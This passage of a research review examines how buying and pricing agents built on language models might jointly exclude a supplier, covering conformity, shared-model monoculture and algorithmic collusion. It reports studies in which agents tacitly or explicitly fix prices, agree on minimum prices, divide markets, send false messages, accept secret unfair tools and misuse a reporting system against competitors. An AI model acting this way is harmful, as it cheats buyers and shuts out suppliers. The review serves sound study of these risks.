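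So a distributor could test its buying agent alone, find no prejudice against any kind of supplier, and still see one develop once the agent dealt with other agents. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to larger populations, using each model's measured response probabilities to simulate them quickly. Interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create one where there had been none. In small groups, chance helped decide which of two words won, but above a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. If refusals behaved like words, a dozen buying agents might exclude a type of supplier in one market and accept it in the next, whereas thousands of copies would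 exclude it everywhere. The lead researchers believe that testing a model by itself cannot reveal such outcomes, according to their university, City St George's.

Larger groups may also be harder to resist. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) distinguishes the majority's influence on an agent's opinion from the model's own bias. In tests of three models in groups of 20 to 500, as groups grew, the majority's influence stayed about the same or increased slightly, while the model's own bias tended to weaken.

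A few agents that never change their choice can overturn an established convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always played the letter the others had abandoned, and measured how many it took to make everyone switch. The threshold ranged from 2% of the population with Llama 3 70B, which is a single agent in a group of 48, to 67% with Llama 2 70B. An earlier experiment with people found a threshold of 25%. In a market, one distributor whose agent never buys from a certain category might lead the others to stop buying from it, and one whose agent keeps buying might lead them to start again. The thresholds vary too much to predict either outcome, and the four models tested all date from 2024 or earlier.

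The game also rewards agents for making the same choice. Distributors usually gain nothing by refusing the same supplier as their rivals, unless they pool orders to get a discount or need parts that fit together.

### Voting to remove a member

Labels may matter more when agents have to single someone out. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game called Exclusion. Each group had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five families of open-weight models. In each round, every remaining agent voted for one peer to remove and sent its choice, with a short message, to two others. An agent that received about two thirds of the votes left the game. The group won if it shrank to a set size in time, so agents had to keep agreeing on whom to remove. Removal carried no penalty, and agents gained nothing by protecting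 their own family.

When agents could see one another's model family, they followed the votes of peers with their own label and split into factions. The researchers scored how closely the factions matched the labels, from about 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The scores were at most 0.08 without labels and between 0.55 and 0.76 with them. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the factions followed the false labels rather than the real families. Arbitrary colours had the same effect. The divisions also made the task harder. With twelve agents, groups that saw the true labels succeeded 61% as often as groups that saw none.

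This seems compatible with Chen's finding that a label does little once a choice requires a sacrifice. Voters in Exclusion gave up nothing by voting, as in Chen's version without a sacrifice, and the agents had to agree on a target without any good reason to prefer one. A shared label gave them an easy way to coordinate. The scores also measure whose votes agents followed, not which families lost members, so they do not show that agents voted outsiders out.

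Buying agents rarely have to agree on a firm to exclude, but they do have to shorten long lists. An agent choosing ten suppliers out of 5,000 needs a reason to drop the rest. In Del Giudice and colleagues' experiments, withholding the labels removed the factions. A distributor could similarly hide irrelevant categories from its agent, such as membership of a trade association, but it couldn't hide a supplier's country if tariffs depend on it.

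### Do the experiments create the effects?

Some researchers doubt that simulated societies of agents show much about social behaviour. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, updated September 2026) audits 576 simulations from 350 papers and finds that 91% of the papers break at least one of six rules of sound design. Current models recognised what the researchers were studying in 65% of cases when shown the instructions for these experiments. An agent that recognises an experiment may act out the expected result. The models also judged that about half of the prompts steered agents towards the behaviour under study.

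One of the five experiments repeated in the audit was about copying. In the original, an agent answered a multiple-choice question after reading how many others had picked each option. When the researchers replaced these counts with a round-table discussion, the agent was less likely to switch its answer to match the others, and in some versions the herd effect disappeared. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses such agents to study human crowds, but less so for buying agents, which may well read bare counts, such as the number of sales or reviews beside a listing. *The PIMMUR Principles* itself exempts studies that are only about how a group of machines behaves.

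Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, made a related objection, that the agents in the letter-matching game might have been reproducing research from their training data. When they described the rules to fourteen models, most recognised a coordination game and knew that repeating a successful choice is a good strategy. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, pointed out that the models took it for a game between two players. If every pair had stuck to its first success, different pairs would have kept different letters and the population would never have agreed. Recall also wouldn't explain why a stubborn minority could overturn a settled convention, or why different models favoured different letters. This is a good defence of the findings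 on bias and tipping. It is less remarkable that the agents converged at all, because the game rewarded them for matching.

Chen's scripted histories hold up best against the objection that the agents were only repeating what they had read. An agent repeating what psychologists have written about group loyalty would favour its own group, and would have no reason to favour the other side after seeing members of its own group do that. The agents may simply have been continuing a pattern in the text, as language models learn to do in training, rather than conforming in any human sense, but a supplier would lose the order either way.

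### From sharing points to refusing to trade

These agents shared points, chose letters or cast votes. None of them refused to trade with anyone, so the findings apply to the valve maker only under further assumptions.

To copy one another, agents need to see how suppliers have been treated. Chen's logs listed every gift. Firms usually keep their purchases confidential, although reviews, sales rankings and published customer lists reveal some of them. An agent can also copy its own past choices. When Chen's agents saw only their own past gifts, thirteen of the fifteen OpenAI models still showed at least 4.5 points of favouritism. A buying agent that once skipped a type of supplier by accident could later find that choice in its log and treat it as a policy.

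A preference must also turn into a refusal. Points are easy to divide, but an order for valves often goes to one supplier, so a slight preference that would lose a candidate two points in Chen's game could lose the valve maker the entire order. The experiments may therefore understate the harm in this respect.

Finally, agents would have to keep avoiding a supplier even when it made a better offer. Chen's agents got nothing in return for their points, whereas a distributor gets valves, so a low price gives it a reason to ignore what other buyers do. In the freight market simulated by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, agents that had favoured the same carrier left it once its price had risen and tried carriers without ratings. None of the experiments on copying tests whether an agent that has watched others avoid a supplier would still avoid it at a lower price. A researcher could test this by giving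 buying agents the same offers at each of several prices and changing only the log of what other buyers had done.

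## Refusal by shared judgement: the same models, data and lists

Agents that never see one another's choices cannot copy them, but they can still refuse the same supplier if they judge it with the same model, learn about it from the same data or check the same list. Researchers call this monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can destroy.

### One model, one data source, one list

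All twelve agents failed to read the valve maker's safety certificate because they shared a model. Job applicants have had similar trouble. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, who was rejected by one employer after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition. Such overlap may be common. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) cites a 2021 report that over a third of the Fortune 100 screened candidates with software from one vendor, HireVue. But employers that share a vendor won't always get the same verdict, because an algorithm can rate an applicant's fit for each employer separately.

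Different models can make the same mistake if they learned from the same data. Many developers have trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a public collection of 14 million labelled photographs. Creel and Hellman describe how these classifiers came to rely on background textures, so they confidently labelled a squirrel on a wet stone as a sea lion. Agents can also look up the same data when they make a decision. Suppose the twelve distributors use models from four developers, but every agent checks suppliers in the same business directory. The directory wrongly lists the valve maker as dissolved because a firm with a similar name has closed. All the models read the entry correctly and all the agents refuse, so switching to another model would make no difference.

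A shared list goes further than shared data because it passes on someone else's judgement. To accept card payments, a shop needs an account with an acquirer, a bank or payment firm that processes its card sales. Mastercard's MATCH file, formerly the Terminated Merchant File, lists merchants whose accounts acquirers have closed for reasons such as fraud or too many disputed payments. Mastercard requires acquirers to search the file before they sign up a merchant, and to add any merchant they drop for one of the specified reasons. It does not check the entries, which normally stay on file for five years. Circulating a list is not in itself an agreement to boycott the merchants on it, and acquirers may accept a listed merchant, but many refuse. One acquirer's mistake can therefore make it very hard for a shop to take cards.

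Acquirers have a good reason to share this information, since they may have to cover the refunds if a merchant disappears. Distributors have similar reasons to buy risk scores for suppliers. But if all twelve distributors tell their agents to reject any supplier that scores below 50, a valve maker whose score slips from 51 to 49 loses twelve customers at once, and each agent logs only the score as the reason.

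### Counting those whom everyone refuses

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this might happen in hiring, using the systemic exclusion rate, the share of applicants whom every firm turns away. In their simulation, each firm ranks all applicants and interviews the top quarter. If n firms ranked applicants at random and independently, each applicant would have a 0.75 probability of being turned away by any one firm and a 0.75ⁿ probability of being turned away by all of them. That is 24% with five firms, 5.6% with ten and 0.3% with twenty. If all the firms used one model to fill the same kind of job, they would produce the same ranking, and 75% of applicants would get no interview however many firms there were.

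In one study, 20 models from five companies rated 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. When 20 firms each drew one of these models at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview from any of them. Mixing models prevented most of the exclusion that a single shared model would cause, but it still excluded about 60 times as many applicants as if the firms had judged them independently.

These figures measure agreement between firms and don't show whether the rejections were mistakes. All the firms in a simulated market were filling the same job, so twenty perfect judges would have chosen the same 25% of applicants and excluded the other 75%. Kim and colleagues accept that some of the excluded CVs may have been a poor fit.

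The researchers used questions with known answers to test whether models share mistakes. Their datasets covered more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

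Chance may be the wrong comparison, because some questions are harder than others. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed data from both leaderboards with a statistical model that allowed for difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. However, this method counts a question as hard if most of the models get it wrong, so a flaw that they all share can look like a hard question. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement. They found it only after adding other companies' models, which had got some of the same questions right.

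This method would count a web page that every model misreads as a hard question, not as evidence of monoculture. The valve maker would lose its customers either way, but the choice of baseline matters for the remedy because it affects whether people blame the page or the models.

### Why different vendors help only partly

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Distributors that each choose the best model they can find, from whichever vendor, may therefore increasingly make the same mistakes. In the hiring simulation, firms that used recent models from five companies excluded somewhat more applicants than firms that drew from all 20 models, but both groups excluded far fewer than firms sharing one model.

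Research on newer models has mostly found similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that choose the better of two answers. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Gemini models had a correlation of 0.40 with one another, so changing provider made the judges no more independent. Adjusting for difficulty left the correlation between leading models almost unchanged. The adjustment measured difficulty by the errors of a separate group of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, so it is less open to the problem that Jo and colleagues identified. The correlation between leading and open-weight models was only 0.07. A distributor could gain some independence by using an open-weight model, but the open-weight judges were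 less accurate on this benchmark.

People's mistakes are correlated too, but perhaps less strongly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. The comparison is rough, since the people answered different questions and GPT-4o is an old model.

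*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) examined when in training models start to agree. It compared the base versions of ten open-weight models, trained only to predict text, with their post-trained versions, trained further to act as assistants. Each model chose which of two applicants to interview, 20 times per pair, and the researchers varied the name and graduation date on one profile to suggest a different race, gender or age. They counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. If each model had independently favoured either applicant with equal probability, about 1% of applicants would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones.

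Most of the increase seems to have come from better judgement. Post-training made the models give more weight to how well an applicant's skills, degree and past jobs matched the vacancy, so they agreed more about who was suitable. It also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. After post-training, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants over 45 and 14.5% for those under 35 with otherwise identical profiles. Shared judgement can combine sound and unsound reasons for refusing, and an overall exclusion rate does not separate them. The test may also overstate exclusion in a real market, because each applicant faced only one rival, the same one for all ten models, so someone paired with an excellent rival would lose every time.

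Gorecki and Hardt (2025) report more reassuring results in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*. They tested 50 language models on six prediction tasks and found that the models were similar but rarely left anyone with no recourse. Changing the wording of the prompt also changed some predictions, even within one model, so two distributors with the same model may reach different verdicts if they give their agents different instructions. Exclusion is also more common when decisions are more selective. The firms in Kim and colleagues' study turned away three applicants in four, which makes total exclusion much more likely than turning away one in four would.

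### What buying agents leave unsold

Most of the research is on hiring, but shopping agents also concentrate their choices on a few products. In Allouah and colleagues' mock store, some staplers never sold, and the favourites depended on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. All three preferred products in the top row of the page, but they favoured different columns. These differences give sellers some protection, since a product that one model overlooks may sell better with another.

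The protection is weaker where the models respond to the same signal. Allouah and colleagues randomly gave some products an "Overall Pick" badge, as a real store might for items it recommends. For a product with a 10% chance of being chosen, the badge raised that chance to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude and 43% with Gemini. A store that gives one stapler the badge therefore takes sales from the other seven, whichever of these models the buyer uses. The badge works like a shared list of firms to choose, rather than firms to avoid.

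A seller can also lose buyers when a developer updates a model. After Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares in the mock store changed substantially, and the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. Such a change affects every buyer who relies on the model at about the same time, even though neither the buyers nor the products have changed.

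All these shopping models date from 2025 or earlier. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) reviews this and other early work. It concludes that agents' demand may be more uniform than people's, but that researchers have hardly studied how this would affect whole markets.

### Is systemic exclusion wrong?

Each of the twelve distributors is free to choose its suppliers, so it is not obvious what makes their combined refusals wrong. Creel and Hellman give an argument that does not depend on anyone having conspired or discriminated:

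1. A single employer or lender that rejects someone for an arbitrary reason does not wrong that person. "Arbitrary" here means that the criterion does not serve the decision-maker's own aims. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but nobody owes it to others to pursue their own interests well.
2. If many employers use the same algorithm, or algorithms trained on the same data, those that misjudge a person will tend to be all of them at once.
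3. Losing most of the opportunities in an important part of life, such as work or credit, is a serious harm that needs a justification.
4. An arbitrary criterion provides no justification, because it does not benefit even the firms that use it.

So the exclusion is morally wrong even though no single rejection was. Creel and Hellman do not fully defend the claim about lost opportunities, but they point out that several moral theories support it, including those based on freedom and on the interests of the worst off. They add that even a criterion that predicts well may not justify exclusion if the harm is great enough.

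The argument fits the misread certificate well. The format of a web page is no evidence of a valve's quality, so refusing the supplier does not help the distributors. The argument does not fit the supplier that cheated, because avoiding cheats does help distributors. It is also weaker for firms than for people, since a company's sales matter morally mainly because its owners and workers depend on them.

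Creel and Hellman propose making decisions less uniform rather than less arbitrary. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. One model might overlook a qualified applicant called Alice, and another might overlook one called Juan. If each firm picks one of these models at random for each decision, Alice and Juan will both get some interviews, and the firms will lose little or nothing.

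The remedy depends on the models making different mistakes. If half of the available models misread the valve maker's page and each distributor draws one at random, the chance that all twelve refuse is 0.5¹², or about one in 4,000. If nine in ten misread it, the chance rises to 28%, and if all of them do, all twelve distributors will refuse despite the randomising.

Creel has developed the argument further in a manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan summarise. The manuscript's version draws on contractualism, the theory that an arrangement is wrong if someone affected by it could reasonably reject it. People whom a uniform system shuts out could reasonably reject it if a practical, cheap alternative would reduce exclusion without just moving it to someone else. Creel's proposed alternative is randomisation by individual firms. This version could protect applicants whom an accurate model ranks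 just below the cut-off, because it does not require the criterion to be arbitrary.

### The case for a shared model

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that monoculture excludes more people. If three candidates apply for two jobs, one will be left without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or two. When a firm's first choice takes another job, the firm moves down its list, and the best remaining candidate may be someone another firm rejected. On this view, the choice of algorithms affects who is left out, but not how many. An applicant who got no interviews in Kim and colleagues' simulation might still find work once the favourites had accepted offers.

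A shared model can even help applicants on average. Peng and Garg predicted this in a theoretical paper in 2024, and Kim and colleagues tested it in a simulated market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs. When all the firms used one model, they made offers to the same people, who could then choose, so the applicants who found jobs got ones they ranked higher on average. That average leaves out the 30 applicants who found no job. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely, which helps people who lack the time to send out many applications. Someone who applied to all 30 firms was about twice as likely to be hired as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

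The point about a fixed number of jobs is convincing for hiring but much less so for suppliers. An employee usually fills one job, whereas one large manufacturer might fill every distributor's orders and leave none for the small valve maker. Acquirers can take on any merchant that meets their standards. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that varied algorithms would let more people through if every firm accepted everyone above a fixed score. They set this case aside because it would require extra jobs, but it fairly describes how firms approve suppliers and merchants.

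Hedden and Raghavan also argue that some exclusions are deserved. Job applicants differ in merit, so they are not covered by the principle, held by some philosophers, that people with equal claims to something scarce should have equal chances of getting it. Suppliers differ in merit too, and a firm whose valves burst should not win orders from one distributor in twelve for the sake of variety. Monoculture may also make unfair exclusions easier to find and correct, because the outcome depends on one algorithm instead of the interaction of many. Repairing the model that misread the certificate could win back all twelve distributors at once, but only if somebody notices the fault.

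Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously the objection that monoculture discourages experiment. They simulated 1,000 people choosing one after another between two options of unknown quality. Each person picked whichever had the better record so far. If the better option had bad luck early on, people stopped choosing it, so nobody gathered the evidence that would have improved its record. This happened more often when everyone saw the same record than when separate groups kept their own. Similarly, a valve maker whose buyers all consult one database could lose them all after a single bad delivery, and with them the chance to improve its record. A distributor that tried the valve maker again would produce information useful to all twelve distributors, but it alone would bear the risk of faulty valves.

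## Refusal for profit: what research on algorithmic collusion shows

In the last version of the valve maker's story, the twelve distributors leave out its cheap valves to protect their margins and the rebates they get from a larger manufacturer. Any one distributor could gain by stocking the valves while the other eleven refuse them, so the refusal lasts only if something deters each distributor from doing so. Firms that jointly keep prices high face the same problem, because each could win customers from the others by charging slightly less. Economists have spent years testing whether algorithms can keep prices high together without being instructed to collude. Their research is the closest evidence on refusal for profit.

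### Learning to punish a price cut

For over a century, US law has tried to keep prices fair by banning secret deals between sellers, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains, but learning algorithms may not need a deal to raise prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues (2020) simulated a market in which two firms set prices using Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error method. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates how much each possible price will earn in the long run, given what both firms charged last time. It starts by trying prices at random, updates the table with the results, and gradually settles on the prices with the highest estimates.

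In this market each unit costs $1 to make. Two competing firms would charge about $1.47, the price at which neither can earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both would charge about $1.92. Given enough time, the programs learned two behaviors that nobody had programmed: they kept prices well above the competitive level, and they answered a price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several rounds.

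Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the experiment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, and their programs' prices settled about 73% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its own price by 1.3 times as much in the next round, and the first program lost money overall.

Many economists doubted that firms would use Q-learning for pricing, because it takes a very long time to train and competitors can easily exploit it. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that newer learning algorithms reach collusive strategies faster, though only in some runs.

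### Language models that set prices

A language model can set prices in a market without first being trained in it. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents into Calvano's market for 300 rounds. In each round, each agent saw both firms' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The agents could not exchange messages. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

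The researchers ran each of two versions of the instructions 21 times. In the first, they repeated that profit came first. In the second, they pointed out that a firm usually sells more if it charges less than its competitor. Prices rose above the competitive level with both. They averaged about $1.69 with the second version. With the first, they were higher and brought the firms' combined profits close to a monopolist's. In February 2026 the team tested GPT-5.2 with the first version. Its prices averaged $1.79, and profits were 22% above the competitive level.

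In some of their notes, the agents expressed concern about price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged about 4 cents more on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. An agent with this concern might also refuse a cheap supplier, since stocking its products could set off a price war.

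A distributor would have trouble discovering this by asking the AI. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not.

### High prices that nobody enforces

High prices alone do not prove that agents are punishing one another, and neither does a price cut in response to a rival's. Even a firm that cares only about this month's profit will lower its price somewhat when a rival does, because it would otherwise lose too many customers. In Calvano's market, such a firm lowers its price by 29 to 44 cents for each dollar a rival cuts. Tran and Yu looked for larger responses. They copied a running market, forced one agent to cut its price in the copy, and compared how its rival behaved in the two versions.

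Of nine language-model agents that set prices without extra training, only GPT-5.2 clearly punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Other agents wrote about price wars but never fought one. Fish and colleagues had inferred punishment partly from how agents' prices followed their rivals' earlier prices. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent whose only goal was profit in the current round, so the pattern is weak evidence of a punishment strategy.

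They also trained a small model against two kinds of opponent. One opponent copied every price the model set, so the model learned that cutting was pointless. The other kept undercutting, and the model learned to match the cuts. When each trained version played against a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But in the first pair, an agent could cut its price by 10% and keep the gain because its rival did not respond. In the second pair, the rival matched the cut, and cutting lost money in four of nine training runs.

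When twelve distributors all refuse a newcomer, their agents could likewise be refusing out of habit or because they expect retaliation if they deal with it. If it is habit, the newcomer may need to persuade only one of them to try its valves. If they expect retaliation, the newcomer has to offer enough to cover what a distributor would lose by being punished.

In theory, prices can also be high without punishment. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024), the first seller uses a "no-regret" algorithm, which over time earns about as much as the best single price would have earned. The second seller sets prices in a pattern that never reacts to the first seller's, so it cannot threaten anyone, yet it earns a fixed share of what a monopolist would. Some researchers have proposed treating a stricter type of no-regret algorithm as competitive by definition. If the first seller uses that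 type, neither seller can gain by switching strategy. *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (2026) argues that this should not be called collusion, because only the second seller is behaving uncompetitively and collusion requires both to be complicit. Buyers overpay whether or not it counts as collusion. If refusals can arise in the same way, a supplier could lose its market even though no distributor's agent would retaliate against another for buying from that supplier.

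### Agents that can send messages

Agents collude more readily when they can talk. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one offered in the first round to "coordinate who covers which niches", which would mean leaving some customers to others. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without a channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic does not report how far above the competitive level these prices were.

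In a less artificial market, explicit schemes to collude were fairly rare. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, examined 2,583 emails from 20 simulations in which agents ran competing vending machines for a year. They classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly because of false claims. About a fifth of the misaligned emails, or less than 3% of all the emails, concerned collusion. An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from another was more likely to send one back.

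Messages also make it easy to propose that someone stay out of a market. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes simulated auctions with three buyers, three sellers and an optional chat. In one game, a seller running on Grok 4 arranged for the sellers to take turns winning and told another seller to sit out when it could not trade profitably. The seller told to sit out was part of the scheme and could expect its turn later, whereas a newcomer shut out by distributors gets nothing in return.

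An agent also has to be willing to join a scheme that harms others. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested this in two four-player games, a bluffing card game and a game about sharing an orchard. They offered an agent either a private channel to one other player or secret hints for the pair. They described the tool as secret and unfair to the others, and the agent could decline without penalty. In the card game, the hints were to leave a partner's bluffs alone and challenge the other players.

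Ten of twelve models accepted both tools, the channel and the hints, at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When the researchers described the same tools neutrally, Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel 100% of the time and the hints 49% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral offer.

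The ten models that accepted the unfair tools also accepted fair ones, open to every player, at least 95% of the time, so some of them may accept almost any tool. These results therefore do not show that the models wanted to harm anyone. Zeng and Rudzicz's results on wording are more worrying for markets. An invitation to exclude a supplier would probably not be labelled unfair. It might be worded as "a shared approach to supplier quality", which an agent that refuses openly unfair schemes could accept.

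### Dividing a market between agents

In the pricing research, the behavior closest to a refusal to deal is market division, in which each firm stops serving some of its customers. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two agents decided how much to produce of two goods over 50 rounds. The agents did not know the number of rounds and could not communicate. In the main version, each firm could make one good for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the price of each good was $100 minus half the number of units of that good on sale.

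Many of the six models tested divided the market. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only seller of one good. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to 73% of its level under competition. Agents never returned to a market they had left.

An agent that had left a market could have gained by returning, at least briefly. If each firm makes only the good it can produce more cheaply, in the most profitable quantity, it earns $1,800 a round. A firm that added 20 units of the other good would earn $200 more, but if its rival responded by competing in both markets, each would earn only about $1,444. Lin and colleagues conclude that the agents stayed out because they expected retaliation. However, the researchers did not force an agent to return to see how its rival would respond, so the agents may just have kept making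 the good that cost them less. The market also divided when the costs differed by only a dollar, which makes this cost explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

Customers in this experiment always had one firm willing to sell to them. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested joint exclusion, in which several agents refuse the same supplier or customer because they all profit from its absence. Two other studies cover parts of the problem. *Algorithmic Predation* (2025) examines how a learning algorithm might drive rivals out by cutting prices, and notes that hardly anyone else has studied this. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), agents could report one another for breaking rules, and some agents that the researchers classed as bad actors misused the reporting system. One reasoned that it should report agents promoting similar products "to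 eliminate competition".

### How a refusal differs from a price

Rivals can usually see a price, but they may never learn of a refusal. The valve maker's unanswered email leaves no public trace, so eleven distributors cannot check that the twelfth has also refused. They may be able to see if it stocks the cheap valve, because it has to advertise the valve to sell it. Joint exclusion is therefore easier to police among shops and distributors than among factories that buy valves for their own machines.

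A seller can also change a price by a cent, and a rival can match the change exactly, but a distributor either stocks a valve or doesn't. A distributor that already refuses the valve can't refuse it any further to punish a rival for stocking it, so it has to respond in some other way, perhaps by stocking the valve too or cutting its own prices.

A refusal targets a single firm, which has a strong interest in ending it. When sellers fix a price, the cost usually falls on many customers, each of whom loses a little. An excluded supplier loses all its distributors at once, and it can offer one of them a special deal to carry its products. The distributors also give up profitable sales as long as they refuse, whereas a firm that keeps its price high earns more on every unit it sells.

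### When joint exclusion pays

Suppose the twelve distributors together sell 1,200 valves a month. If they all refuse the newcomer, each sells 100 of the larger manufacturer's valves and makes a profit of $10 a valve, including the rebate. If they all stock the newcomer's valve, competition cuts the profit to $6 a valve. If only one stocks it, that distributor sells 200 valves at a profit of $8 a valve until the others react.

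| What the distributors do | Monthly profit |
|---|---|
| All twelve refuse the newcomer | $1,000 each |
| One stocks its valve | $1,600 for that one, about $909 for each of the others |
| All twelve stock its valve | $600 each |

Each distributor earns $400 more a month when all twelve refuse to stock the valve than when they all stock it. But any one of them can gain $600 in a month by stocking it while the others refuse. The simplest punishment is for the other eleven to stock the valve too. They would want to do so anyway to stop losing customers, so the threat is believable, and the punishment would look like ordinary competition to an outsider.

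If the punishment is permanent, a defector earns $1,600 once and $600 a month from then on. With a monthly discount factor δ, continuing to refuse is at least as good when

1,000 / (1 − δ) ≥ 1,600 + 600δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.6. Most firms care about next month far more than that. However, a distributor also has to consider that the exclusion may collapse anyway. If each of the other eleven has a 1% chance per month of stocking the valve for its own reasons, the exclusion survives a given month with a probability of 0.99¹¹, or about 0.9. Even a perfectly patient distributor should then behave as if δ were about 0.9. More distributors would lower this figure further.

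Slow detection weakens the threat. If the others take T months to notice the defection, the condition becomes δᵀ ≥ 0.6. At δ = 0.9, the exclusion holds only if they notice within four months. A distributor that can sell the cheap valve quietly to a few large customers therefore has more reason to defect than one that has to list it online.

A shorter punishment could also work. At δ = 0.9, two months of competition would cost the defector $684 in present value, more than the $600 it gained. But all twelve would then have to stop offering a valve that their customers now know is cheap, which is harder than raising a price again after a price war.

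The newcomer can try to pay a distributor to defect. At δ = 0.9, permanently losing $400 a month costs a distributor $3,600 in present value, and defecting brings in an extra $600, so any payment above $3,000 would make defection worthwhile. The larger manufacturer can respond by withdrawing other rebates, worth $700 a month, from any distributor that stocks the newcomer. A lone defector then earns $900 instead of $1,600, which is less than the $1,000 it gets by refusing. Each distributor therefore refuses even if no other would retaliate, so agents that ignore one another completely could maintain such an exclusion.

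Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a similar alignment of interests between firms at different levels of a market. A platform learned how to rank products and sellers learned how to describe them, while an AI shopping agent with known biases chose what to buy. When both sides learned to exploit those biases, consumer surplus fell by 37%. The platform and sellers did not communicate or react to each other, and neither side had an incentive to undercut the other. The shopping agent was a formula based on measurements of language models, so the result depends on how well the formula describes their behavior.

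Researchers could adapt Tran and Yu's method to test joint exclusion. They would copy a market in which every agent refuses the newcomer, force one agent to stock it, and see whether the others respond. They could also run the market again without the manufacturer's rebates to see whether the agents had been refusing for the money.

### Simulated markets and real ones

The main objection to applying this research is that the markets it studies are too simple. Most have two firms, constant costs and no firms entering or leaving. A real distributor sells thousands of products, and its costs and competitors keep changing. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) notes that most evidence on agents' market conduct comes from simulations, and that few studies observe agents trading together in a live market.

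Fish and colleagues answered part of this objection by varying their own market. Prices stayed above the competitive level when demand fluctuated at random, when one firm's product was better, and when the two agents had different instructions. Anthropic's agents colluded in groups of up to eight.

Collusion may be harder to sustain when a new firm replaces an old one. In a small trial for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), agents running on GPT-6-Luna reached collusive prices in three of five markets. When both firms stayed, prices remained in the collusive range for all 30 subsequent rounds across those three markets. When a new agent replaced one firm, prices remained there for only 9 of 30. Customers did not benefit, because the new agents started with even higher prices. A new buying agent, by contrast, might stock the cheap valve simply because it had no history of refusing it.

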